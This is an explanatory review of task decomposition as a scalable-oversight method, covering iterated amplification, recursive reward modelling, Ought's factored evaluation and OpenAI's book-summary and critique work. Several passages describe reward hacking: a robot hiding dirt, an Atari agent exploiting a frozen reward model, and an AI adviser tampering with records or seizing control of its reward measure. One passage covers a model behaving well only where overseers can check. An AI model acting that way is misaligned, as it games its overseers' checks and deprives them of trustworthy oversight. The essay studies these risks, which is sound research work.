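# Task decomposition as a default approach to aligning AI systems: the case for it, its limits, and who should work on it

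## What it means to split a task for training or evaluation

Task decomposition is an approach to aligning AI systems, which means getting them to do what people want. Someone splits a task that people cannot demonstrate or judge as a whole into parts that they can, then uses the parts to train or evaluate a system on the whole task. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the non-profit Ought have all worked on versions of the idea, mostly because it might let them extend a familiar training method to tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

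In training from human feedback, people compare two outputs from a model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people who can tell good work from bad. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) gives two reasons why such people may not be available. Checking the work may take too long, or it may require expertise that the available people lack. The paper's example, a summary of an entire sub-field of research, has both problems.

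When quality takes too long to judge, developers may train a model on a quicker measure, and the model can learn to do well on that measure while doing badly at the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants, roughly, an office that would satisfy someone who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the developers check only whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can pass that test by hiding the mess under the rug. The term *scalable oversight* comes from this paper, which uses it for the problem of supervising a system well with limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) moved the emphasis from time to skill, defining it as the problem of supervising systems that may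 outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Researchers now also use the term loosely for any method of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, and decomposition is one family of such methods.

How a task should be split depends on whether reviewers lack time or skill. If the only problem is that a book is long, it is enough to divide up the reading. But if the reviewer does not know the field, the split has to turn an expert's question into questions that a non-expert can answer, which is much harder. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the shortage of time will become a problem first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and in leading open-source AI projects Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review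 comments per line. An expert could presumably understand much of that code, but there is too much of it to review.

Work on decomposition usually belongs to what the researcher Paul Christiano named *prosaic alignment*, which means aligning AI systems built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for new theories of intelligence. In 2016 he argued that people might reach human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of that above 10%. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) could then produce very capable systems, but only ones that optimise some concrete, easily calculated signal, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a signal. He saw no reason to expect that building the systems would teach anyone how, so he thought the work should start with existing methods. Decomposition is an attempt to build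 that signal from judgements people can already make.

### The tree and its two operations

Wu and colleagues describe decomposition as a tree. The task somebody cares about is at the top. It splits into simpler subtasks whose answers would help a person do or judge it, and those subtasks split in turn until the parts, called *leaf tasks*, are small enough for someone to do or judge directly. In one of their illustrations, "write a research report on climate change interventions" leads to a request for the most promising interventions, which leads to questions such as "how effective is reducing food waste?"

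Whoever works through the tree, person or model, needs two operations:

- *Decompose*: given a task, ask for answers to a set of simpler tasks.
- *Respond*: given the answers to those simpler tasks, answer the original one. At a leaf there are no simpler answers to draw on, and the respond step is just doing the task.

Any task that can be split can go through this loop recursively. For some tasks, the splitting is trivial. To summarise a book, Wu and colleagues used a fixed algorithm to cut the text into chunks. A model summarised each chunk, then summarised those summaries, and so on until there was a single summary of the whole book, so the model only had to learn to respond. Most tasks have no such ready-made split, so someone has to choose the sub-questions, which may take as much understanding of the subject as answering them.

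Even the book could not be split into fully independent parts. A passage from chapter twenty makes little sense to a reader who has not met the characters, so Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages along with each new one. The *factored cognition* hypothesis holds that complex thinking can be done through many small, largely self-contained tasks, and it rests on how often fixes like this are enough. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course on AI safety, frames it as whether the contributions of workers who each have perhaps fifteen minutes and "don't know the big picture" can be combined to solve a difficult problem. The hypothesis is about thinking in general and doesn't specify a training method, so someone could accept it and still doubt that it helps with alignment. Wu and colleagues left open how far natural tasks can be split.

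### Doing, judging and training

People use the word "decomposition" for three activities, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

One kind of splitting divides the work of doing a task, which is now routine in language models. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use more computation when answering a question, and sorts them by who splits the task. In some, human designers fix the subtasks in advance, such as design, coding, review and testing for a software project. In others, the model picks its own subtasks, which is more flexible but less stable, since it may skip a necessary subtask or add irrelevant ones. All these methods aim for a more accurate answer and can succeed even if no person can check the work, so their gains are rather weak evidence about oversight.

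*Factored evaluation* uses the tree only to judge the work, which a person or a model produces whole. Ought (2020) tested this on claims about film reviews. An expert who had read a whole review wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Ought then showed each step of the argument to several participants who had not seen the other steps, and asked them how likely that step was to hold.

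The third use gets a training signal from a split of either kind, which makes decomposition an alignment method. In the book project, Wu and colleagues picked a node in the tree and ran the current model on everything beneath it to produce the inputs. A person then wrote a good summary of those inputs, or compared two that the model had written. The model was trained on that summary or comparison, and no reward passed to other nodes. The person never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same judgements on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. Two general training schemes, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, rest on the same idea. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes them, the first trains a model to imitate a person who splits questions with the model's help, and the second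 uses trained models to help people evaluate the next, harder task.

Checkers need to be more reliable when their judgments are used for training than when they are used for a single evaluation. In a single evaluation, a blind spot does no harm if the work happens not to contain the kind of error the checkers miss. But training rewards whatever gets past the checkers, thousands of times over, so the model tends to learn to exploit the blind spot.

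### A literature review with 40 claims

Suppose a model has written a literature review on whether later school starts improve exam results. The review has four sections, each with ten factual claims and a short conclusion, and each claim cites a source. It concludes that later starts help. A reviewer has one afternoon to decide whether an education ministry can rely on the review, and reading all the cited papers would take weeks. She splits the judging as follows.

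| Question | Number of checks | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source support this claim? | 40 (the leaves) | One sentence of the review and the passage it cites |
| If these ten claims are true, does the section's conclusion follow? | 4 | Ten claims and one conclusion, without the sources |
| If the four conclusions are true, does the overall conclusion follow? | 1 | Four section conclusions and the final one |

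The leaves are easy to check. Claim 17, for example, is that a trial in twelve schools found higher mathematics scores after a fifty-minute delay. The checker opens the cited passage, finds that result and answers yes. This takes a few minutes and no knowledge of sleep or schooling, so the reviewer can hand all 40 leaves to other people or to models.

The 45 verdicts then have to be combined into one. Ought used a weakest-link rule, under which the whole argument failed if judges thought any single step unlikely to hold. The alternative is to report the share of claims that pass, but a review with one false claim in 40 would then score 97.5%, even if its conclusion depended on that claim. The weakest-link rule avoids this problem, but it also lets one mistaken rejection fail a sound review, and even if checkers rarely make mistakes, the chance of a mistaken rejection adds up over 40 claims.

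Suppose that six larger trials found no effect, and the review mentions none of them. All 40 leaf checkers correctly say yes. The section checkers also say yes, because the ten claims they see do support the conclusion. The reviewer built the tree from the text of the review, so the missing trials appear nowhere in it. She could add the question of which relevant trials the review leaves out. It is too big for one leaf, since answering it takes a literature search and some sense of what counts as relevant, but it might split further into a list of database searches and a yes-or-no check on each result. The method could therefore catch the omission, but only if someone thinks to look for it, and no leaf checker is in a position to do that.

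Checkers can miss a misleading argument in much the same way. For example, all ten claims in a section might come from a single data set, so what reads like ten findings is closer to one. No checker can notice this, because a leaf checker sees only one citation and the section checker sees the ten claims without their sources. The reviewer could fix this by showing section checkers the citations, but that would make each section checker's task bigger.

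Ought's film-review experiment ran into the first of these problems. Under one setting of the scoring rule, 9 of the 49 arguments passed although their main claim was false, and in 8 of those 9 the judges missed that key evidence was absent. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's *political* statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that he was glad because of its politics. In fact, he was pleased by its artistic take on history. The opposing expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations from the text, and no sentence in it stated the objection. The study was small and exploratory. Ought proposed letting opponents state objections in their own words, which might have caught some of these errors, but had not tried it.

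Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested misleading arrangement more directly in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took accurate summaries of books and television episodes, had a model break each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth story in the wrong order, and so with the wrong causes. Each event on its own remained true. They then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the accurate summaries from the shuffled ones, on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and verifies each one, scored 50.45. The same underlying model, reading each text whole, scored 64.23. That is also poor, but the model was a small one from 2024, and a newer one reading the whole text would probably score higher. A newer model would help FactScore much less, because a checker that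 looks at facts one at a time has no access to their order. When Zheng and colleagues added a check on the order of events, their method beat the earlier fact-by-fact checkers by more than 8%. Once someone has identified a gap like this, they can often add a question to the tree to cover it.

### How decomposition differs from its neighbours

Three other oversight methods come up alongside decomposition, and the borders are not sharp.

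In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which has the better case. The judge usually reads the entire exchange, whereas a judge in factored evaluation sees only one step. Like factored evaluation, debate breaks a hard question into points that a person can assess, and Wu and colleagues count it among the proposals that reduce a task to parts people can supervise.

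*Process supervision* gives a model feedback on the steps of its work, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. The steps are a kind of decomposition, and AGISF Week 4 describes the method as relying on reasoning that people can follow piece by piece. But they follow the order in which the model did the work, and an evaluator may divide the judging differently, as with the 40 claims. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for feedback on steps comes mainly from mathematics and code. Steps in open-ended work often lack the checkable answers that steps in those fields often have.

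The third method trains a strong model on labels from a weaker model or a person, without splitting the task, in the hope that the strong model will learn what the labels were meant to convey and do better than the labels themselves. thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, quotes an OpenAI plan to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and, separately, to study how models generalise to tasks nobody can supervise. In practice decomposition also relies on generalisation. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained only on the first branch of the tree, which covers an early part of each book, could summarise whole books.

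### The two disputes

The first dispute is whether decomposition works. That depends on whether hard problems split into parts that people can judge, whether judging the parts catches the errors that matter, and how the answers change as models and decomposition trees grow. Decomposition has a limited track record for an idea of its age. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that scalable oversight has made progress in limited settings, but they know of no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production. Companies do not publish everything they do, so some may use one without documenting it publicly.

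The second is who should work on it. A method that lets people train models on work they could not otherwise judge also makes the models more useful, so a *capabilities team*, whose job is to make models more able or useful, has good reason to want it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that scalable oversight techniques are "not uniquely useful for safety" and warns that they could push capabilities past what people can monitor. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports the charge that the whole field is late-stage capabilities work, but lists it, along with arguments on the other side, under "dubious intuitive arguments". If the charge is right, researchers at universities, non-profits and public bodies might do better to work on something else. One commenter on the forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*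 argued that companies will make superhuman training techniques a top priority as soon as the problem becomes tractable, so alignment researchers need not. Another replied that the danger comes mainly from building ever larger models, and that refusing to align them on complex tasks would not reduce it.

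## The case for decomposition as a way to supervise stronger models

In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, expected training from human feedback to start failing as models become able to do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. A design for a city's transit system is probably already too hard for people to evaluate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that a model could learn to imitate human judgements of transit designs, but those judgements may be far from the best possible. It could also learn from how real systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years.

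The people who developed decomposition think a person can supervise such tasks with help from models that people have already supervised on easier tasks. They differ on whether that person should demonstrate how to split and combine questions, judge the finished work, or supervise every step.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's scheme, *iterated amplification*, works through the tree of subtasks one layer at a time:

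1. The overseer takes a question, such as which of two transit designs is better, and asks a subquestion that would help answer it, such as which design costs less.
2. A copy of the current model answers. The overseer asks further subquestions, each of which goes to another copy.
3. The overseer combines the answers into an answer to the original question. For the transit designs this involves value judgements, such as which risks the city should accept.
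4. Developers train the model to predict that final answer from the question alone.
5. The cycle starts again with the better model.

As a recurrence, this is

Xₙ₊₁ = Train(Amplify(H, Xₙ))

Xₙ is the model after n rounds, and X₀ answers at random. H is the overseer. Amplify(H, Xₙ) is the overseer working with several copies of Xₙ, who together answer a question Q with

A = H(Q, Q₁, Xₙ(Q₁), …, Qₖ, Xₙ(Qₖ))

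where Q₁ to Qₖ are the subquestions and Xₙ(Q₁) is the model's answer to the first of them. Train means ordinary supervised learning on many pairs of Q and A. The pairs have to cover the subquestions as well as the questions anyone cares about, because the model will have to answer both.

In the first round the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what the overseer can answer alone. In the second, the overseer can rely on the model for those questions and so answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer. If the overseer asks five subquestions every time and the model learns perfectly, X₁ answers like one person, X₂ like a person with five assistants, and X₆ like a hierarchy of 3,906 people. Nobody has to run that hierarchy, because each round adds one layer to a model that has already learned the layers below.

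Each round of training only has to improve slightly on the last. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than a single copy, their answers are still a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel, and there are no office politics to manage.

The loop closely resembles the method behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. AlphaGo Zero searched through possible moves, trained a network to predict the moves the search would select, then searched again with the improved network. Go's rules determine who won, but iterated amplification has no external score, so a good answer is defined only by how the overseer splits questions and combines the results.

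Christiano used induction to explain why he hoped the final model would do what people want. The first overseer has the right intentions. If an overseer and models with the right intentions keep them when they work together, and if training passes those intentions on to the next model, then every model in the sequence has them. He thought training would pass them on as long as the overseer was smart enough, relative to the new model, to see what that model was doing. The overseer should be, since it includes several copies of a model nearly as good as the new one. He also expected almost all the difficulty to be in one of the two steps, either the teamwork or the training.

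### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human overseer.

| Problem | What the model had to answer | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | Given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z), what is the value of x? | 6,000 |
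| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which tree contains this point, in a collection of trees with 64 points? | 20,000 |

Most of the splits are simple. To find where an item lands after 40 repeats of a shuffle, the algorithm asks where it lands after 20, then asks where an item in that position lands after 20 more. When the question is down to a single shuffle, it looks up the result, and it always gets the right answer. The split for shortest paths is stranger, because it only slightly improves the model's guesses and never works out a path directly. The algorithm collects two guesses at the first step of the route, one of which may be a random neighbour, and uses the model's own distance estimates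 to choose between them.

To consult the overseer as little as possible, the researchers trained a second model to predict the overseer's subquestions and final answers. This second model then generated the data for the main model. They began with problems of size 8 and made them harder, up to size 64, whenever the main model reached 85% accuracy.

The baseline was a model trained directly on the correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. It used no correct answers, only the thousands of calls to the overseer in the table, while direct training used tens of millions of correct answers.

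This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable, which was not obvious, since the model's training target changes as it learns. It is also a little evidence about how errors build up. In the shuffling problem, the overseer and model together were slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was one level down, because several subanswers all had to be right. The model still learned the hard cases, but this overseer never split a question badly, as a human overseer sometimes will.

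Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that they had not tested "whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or whether a model could learn the messier splits that people would produce. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, describes two abilities that people would need, both of which the experiment assumed. The first is identifying the parts of a large task. For defending a computer network, these would be attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is doing the smallest tasks, such as telling whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

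It also trained the model to imitate answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that, for many important uses, developers would instead learn a reward from the overseer and its assistants and train the model to maximise it.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from DeepMind, proposed something close to this, starting from ordinary training with human feedback:

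1. Developers train an assistant, A₁, on a task that people can judge alone.
2. A person uses A₁ to help judge a model's work on a harder task, and a reward model learns to predict those judgements.
3. Developers train the new model, A₂, to score well with that reward model.
4. A₂ helps people judge a harder task still, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, Rₖ = Fit(H, Aₖ₋₁) and Aₖ = Reinforce(Rₖ). Developers fit the reward model Rₖ to judgements that a person H makes with help from the previous assistant, Aₖ₋₁. They then train the new assistant, Aₖ, by reinforcement learning against Rₖ. In practice the two steps run at the same time, because the person has to judge what the new assistant is currently producing.

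"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. A person judging a draft unaided would have to read the whole book. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose, and the person would judge the book with the help of their reports. Most educated people could do the assistants' work themselves, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way.

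A question that Leike and colleagues use, "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?", shows how recursive reward modelling differs from the 2018 version of iterated amplification. An expert might split it into questions about the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. Under iterated amplification, the expert demonstrates this split and the model learns to give the resulting answers. Under recursive reward modelling, the expert only judges the final estimate, with help, and the model can reach it by any method. The model could therefore find solutions nobody would have thought of, but also answers that merely look good. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating expert reasoning would produce systems that people could better understand and trust, but might not be economically competitive.

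Reward modelling still requires dividing up the evaluation, and the parts have to cover every aspect of the output. If nobody assesses one aspect of the novel, the model may do anything with that aspect. Leike and colleagues suggested having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and a second look for aspects the first left out. This might have caught the missing trials in the school-start review.

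Geoffrey Irving, who proposed AI debate with Christiano and Amodei in 2018, used complexity theory to argue that a few levels of assistance could greatly extend what a person can supervise. A person who can check a condition φ can supervise a model's search for some x that satisfies it, written ∃x φ(x), by checking the x that the model proposes. An assistant extends this to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which means that some x satisfies the condition whatever y is. For example, x might be a program and y a claim that it contains a bug, with φ true when the claim is mistaken. Nobody can check every possible claim, but if an assistant looks for the most damaging one, the person only has to check that. Each further level of assistance adds another "for some" or "for all", and mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with a finite number of these.

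The argument assumes an assistant that finds the worst bug whenever there is one, and a person who judges each claim correctly. It gives an upper limit on what the method could supervise, and real systems will fall short of that limit by an unknown amount. Debate has a similar structure but relies on its own assumption that telling the truth is easier for a debater than lying. Christiano has said that he and Irving regard debate and iterated amplification as nearly equivalent, so that probably either both will work or neither will.

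### Ought's argument for supervising process

In iterated amplification, developers use the tree of subtasks only to produce training data, then discard it. The finished model may solve the task in a completely different way. Andreas Stuhlmüller and his colleague Byun at Ought wanted to keep the tree. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, they argue for process-based systems, in which people understand and supervise every step, over systems trained end to end on results.

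People already trust a lot of work because they know how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, although nobody had launched anything very similar. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies this reasoning to AI. To answer a question from the web, for example, developers could train one model to write search queries, another to pull relevant extracts from the results, and a third to summarise them. Each model would learn from human demonstrations of its own task or feedback on it. OpenAI's WebGPT only partly followed this approach, because it learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answers.

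Ought gave two reasons to prefer training AI on process rather than outcomes. First, some of the most valuable tasks, such as forecasting over several decades, setting AI policy and alignment research, don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from. Second, if developers can only train on outcomes, AI will improve faster at tasks with quick feedback, like persuading people in short conversations or keeping them watching videos.

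The other reason is that models can game outcomes. Suppose developers train an AI business adviser on the returns that follow its advice. It learns to do whatever raises the recorded returns, and a capable enough system could do that by tampering with the records or corrupting the people who keep them. Under process supervision, a person with good AI tools judges each proposed action before anyone takes it. Later results don't affect the reward, so the adviser gains nothing by tampering. It could still learn to make bad proposals sound good. Ought hoped to limit this by keeping each component small, so that no part of the system could build up much knowledge that people lack.

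Christiano also prefers judging proposed actions before they are carried out, but he sees a drawback. A model may learn things about the effects of its actions that the overseer doesn't know, and an overseer who sees only the plan cannot reward the model for using that knowledge. A model that learns from results would do better, but at some point it might get the highest reward by seizing control of whatever measures the results. Writing around 2023, he thought neither problem was serious yet and expected real systems to combine both approaches. Leike gave results a larger role, but he left open whether checking code is still easier than writing it when the checker may not run it. Running code to check it is a bad idea if it might contain a trojan.

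Ought acknowledged that developers face pressure to train systems on outcomes. They can nearly always raise a given score by training all the components together, but then nobody can interpret a component on its own. This happened in both computer vision and language processing. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ought argued that process-based systems were still ahead because most of the world's software used little machine learning, but that would be hard to argue now.

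### Why decomposition became a default

Christiano has called decomposition a core part of the default approach to prosaic alignment at all the labs. Labs probably use it in large part because it is convenient. A company that trains models with human feedback already has people who judge outputs, a reward model and a reinforcement learning system. It can try recursive reward modelling by giving the judges an AI assistant and keeping the rest the same. It doesn't need a mathematical theory of human values or a new kind of network, and it can start before anyone knows whether the method works for the hardest tasks. Leike and colleagues said they wanted a "minimal viable product" for alignment and did not intend to sketch a solution to every safety problem.

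The method may also sacrifice little performance. Leike and colleagues and Christiano both required this, because if safe training produces noticeably worse systems, somebody will use unsafe ones. Doubling the computation per question, as in the 2018 experiment, may be acceptable, but that figure may not carry over to large models and human overseers.

Supervision should also improve along with the models, because a better model is a better assistant. Ordinary progress in machine learning therefore improves oversight without anyone having to redesign it, while many other safety methods have to be updated for each new model. But assistants may not get better at finding flaws as fast as the models they check get better at producing flaws that are hard to find.

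### What has to be true

The case rests on four assumptions.

1. *Tasks split.* People have to be able to divide the tasks that matter into parts that they, or models they trust, can handle. Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often do far better than any one member. Critics reply that some problems need one mind to hold all the pieces together.

2. *Checking is easier than doing.* Leike's examples are that people can choose a good phone without being able to build one, and can tell who is winning a match that they could never play in. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. There are exceptions. For a yes-or-no question, checking the answer can take as much work as finding it, although Leike and colleagues argue that it becomes easier if the model also has to explain itself.

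3. *Training preserves the overseer's intent.* Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what a person wants accurately enough, since most people manage to learn this about each other. They also show how it can fail. In one Atari experiment, researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score that the reward model assigned kept rising while the agent's real score in the game collapsed. Updating the reward model with new human feedback during training helps, because people can correct the loopholes that the agent finds.

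4. *Small errors do not compound.* Suppose an answer needs five correct subanswers, and each is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the answer is right about 90% of the time. An answer that needs five of those is right about 60% of the time, and one level further up the figure is 8%. Overseers could put each question to three copies of the model and take the majority answer, which would cut a 2% error rate to about 0.1%. But that also assumes independent errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Leike and colleagues called the accumulation of errors an important open question.

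The first two are partly matters of degree. A company could use decomposition for tasks that split well and another method for the rest. The last two are harder to relax, because a model that has learned the wrong goal, or a slightly wrong standard, then helps train its successors.

### Leike's narrower aim

By 2023 Leike had a more modest goal for the method. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), he described the plan of a new OpenAI team he led with Ilya Sutskever. The team wanted to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to work out how to align much more capable systems, all within four years. Leike did not claim to know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He thought that aligning the next generation of models was a much easier problem, and that those models could help align the generation after them.

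In his talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. Checking a large program for bugs might be a level-two task, since a person who would never find a bug can often confirm it once a model has pointed to the line. If useful alignment research is also at level two, people can supervise it with a single layer of assistance, and errors have little chance to compound. Leike agreed with an audience member that level two would get people very far.

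The case therefore depends mostly on the second assumption. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". In the talk, he argued that otherwise researchers could not convince one another of good ideas and would each have to come up with them independently. That is a fair reason to think that experts can recognise good work, but a weaker one to think they can reject bad work from a model that was rewarded in training for persuading them. Leike raised this objection himself. He added that a model might become better than its overseers at telling which level a task is on, and could then behave well only where they can check its work. He did not know how to rule this out.

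Leike proposed a way to measure whether assistance works. Researchers take a real answer from a model and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show a judge one of the two, with or without an assistant, and record whether the judge finds the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know whether the judge is right, even on a task that people normally can't evaluate. A listener objected that the assistant might learn to spot altered text, whether or not the alteration did any harm. Leike agreed that this could be quite difficult to avoid.

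## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Ought have done with it

When Christiano called decomposition part of the default approach at all the labs, he could have meant what the companies plan, what their researchers study, or how they train the models they sell. Outsiders who have tried to list everyone's research mostly support the first two readings. Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, recorded OpenAI and Ought as focused on scalable oversight and DeepMind as partly so, but not Anthropic. In 2023 the researcher Gavin, in the first edition of a yearly index of safety research, wrote that the big labs "seem to be betting the farm on scalable oversight". The third edition is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Together the three give a rough history:

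| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recursive reward modelling, then automating alignment research; about 30 alignment researchers | The Superalignment team, with perhaps 30 staff | No public alignment agenda and no named successor to Superalignment |
| DeepMind | Many topics, including debate; 20 to 25 people on two alignment teams | A team that aims to help people supervise strong systems | An "amplified oversight" team, one of several safety teams |
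| Anthropic | Interpretability, and training models to be helpful, honest and harmless | Work with New York University on getting truthful answers to questions people cannot check | A "scalable alignment" team under Leike, one of 13 |

Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in these lists and used only public information. The lists also track scalable oversight, which is much broader than decomposition. Gavin wrote two sentences on decomposition itself, one of which reported that recursive reward modelling was "supposedly not dead". The 2025 edition has headings for debate and for weak models supervising strong ones, but none for decomposition.

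Neither of these is the default if "default" means what most people at the companies do. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' outputs with ordinary training methods, and between 2 and 20 work on using weak models to supervise strong ones. What each laboratory built is a better guide than headcounts to what decomposition has produced.

### OpenAI's book summaries

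The 2021 book project is still the fullest published trial of decomposition as a training method on a realistic task. Summarizing books is a good test because nobody can judge a summary quickly, but someone can read the book afterwards and check whether the method worked.

Wu and colleagues used two sizes of GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. The training books averaged over 100,000 words, so they had to be split for the model as well as for the people. Each summary was meant to be five to ten times shorter than its input. Reducing 100,000 words to about 300 takes three rounds of summarizing at about sevenfold each, and books of several hundred thousand words needed another round.

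Labellers compared pairs of the model's summaries and judged how good each one was for its length, because otherwise the model might have learned to favour longer summaries. They checked each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the bottom level was a set of model-written summaries. A labeller could therefore approve an accurate summary of an inaccurate one, with no way of detecting the earlier error.

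The order of training also mattered. Each round changed the model, and with it the summaries it would later have to summarise, so the model kept receiving inputs unlike those it had trained on. To deal with this, the team started with the opening passages of each book, typically 10 to 13 of them, then added the summary directly above them, and finally moved to the whole tree. They moved to the next stage once the earlier summaries looked good enough.

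For the final test they took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the models to have seen. Two people read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. Of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model, just over 5% got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but the model's were much worse on average. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries was better, so the ratings were reasonably consistent.

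Two other results are more informative about decomposition than the headline scores. First, whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors from each level accumulating in the final summary. Second, training on the whole tree did not help. A model trained only on the opening branch did about as well, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including the changing inputs, but do not determine the cause.

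The project also offers some evidence on whether people should demonstrate work or judge it, a point on which iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling differ. On the bottom-level task, with the smaller model, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone. Comparisons also took people a third as long as demonstrations. So once a model is fairly competent, judging its work seems to be a better use of people's time than demonstrating the task, at least for summaries of short passages.

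Some failures came directly from splitting the books into passages. Given a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the main character's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. The best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir from a model trained on comparisons starts with his election as president and skips his childhood, his marriage and the campaign. The best-rated one from a model trained only to imitate people abruptly introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. Many summaries read like lists of events.

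Wu and colleagues thought that replacing the fixed algorithm with a model that learned how to split the book might avoid some of these errors. They were less hopeful about themes that build up through small details, such as a growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor to appear in any chapter summary, so the top-level summariser never receives it.

The book-summarization project showed that people can train a model on work they have not read, with a small fraction of the usual effort, and get a mediocre but real result. It could not show whether anyone can find a good way to split a harder task, because a book is already in order and an algorithm divided the text. The project is also dated in one respect, since models can now take in an entire novel at once and don't need it split up, but the person checking the summary still hasn't read the novel.

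### Model-written critiques

OpenAI next dropped most of the tree. A person judges a whole piece of work with the help of a model's critique, a written comment that points to a specific flaw. The question "Is this summary good?" then becomes, in part, "Does the passage contradict the summary's third sentence?", which is a leaf task. Nobody has to design the split in advance, because the model chooses which flaw to point out.

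Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of short summaries that answered a question about a passage. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. This held both for summaries in which models or people had made accidental errors and for summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work, even though that work had fewer obvious faults.

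Saunders and colleagues also found, less encouragingly, that a model's ability to explain what was wrong with an answer lagged behind its ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Even large models seemed to detect problems that they could not, or did not, put into words. Assisted evaluation relies on models to describe such problems.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class model, to critique computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the team knew what the critic should find. This is close to the test that Leike had proposed and is open to the same objection, that the critic might learn to spot tampering rather than mistakes. The team therefore also tested the critic on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, and people preferred its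 critiques of these to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

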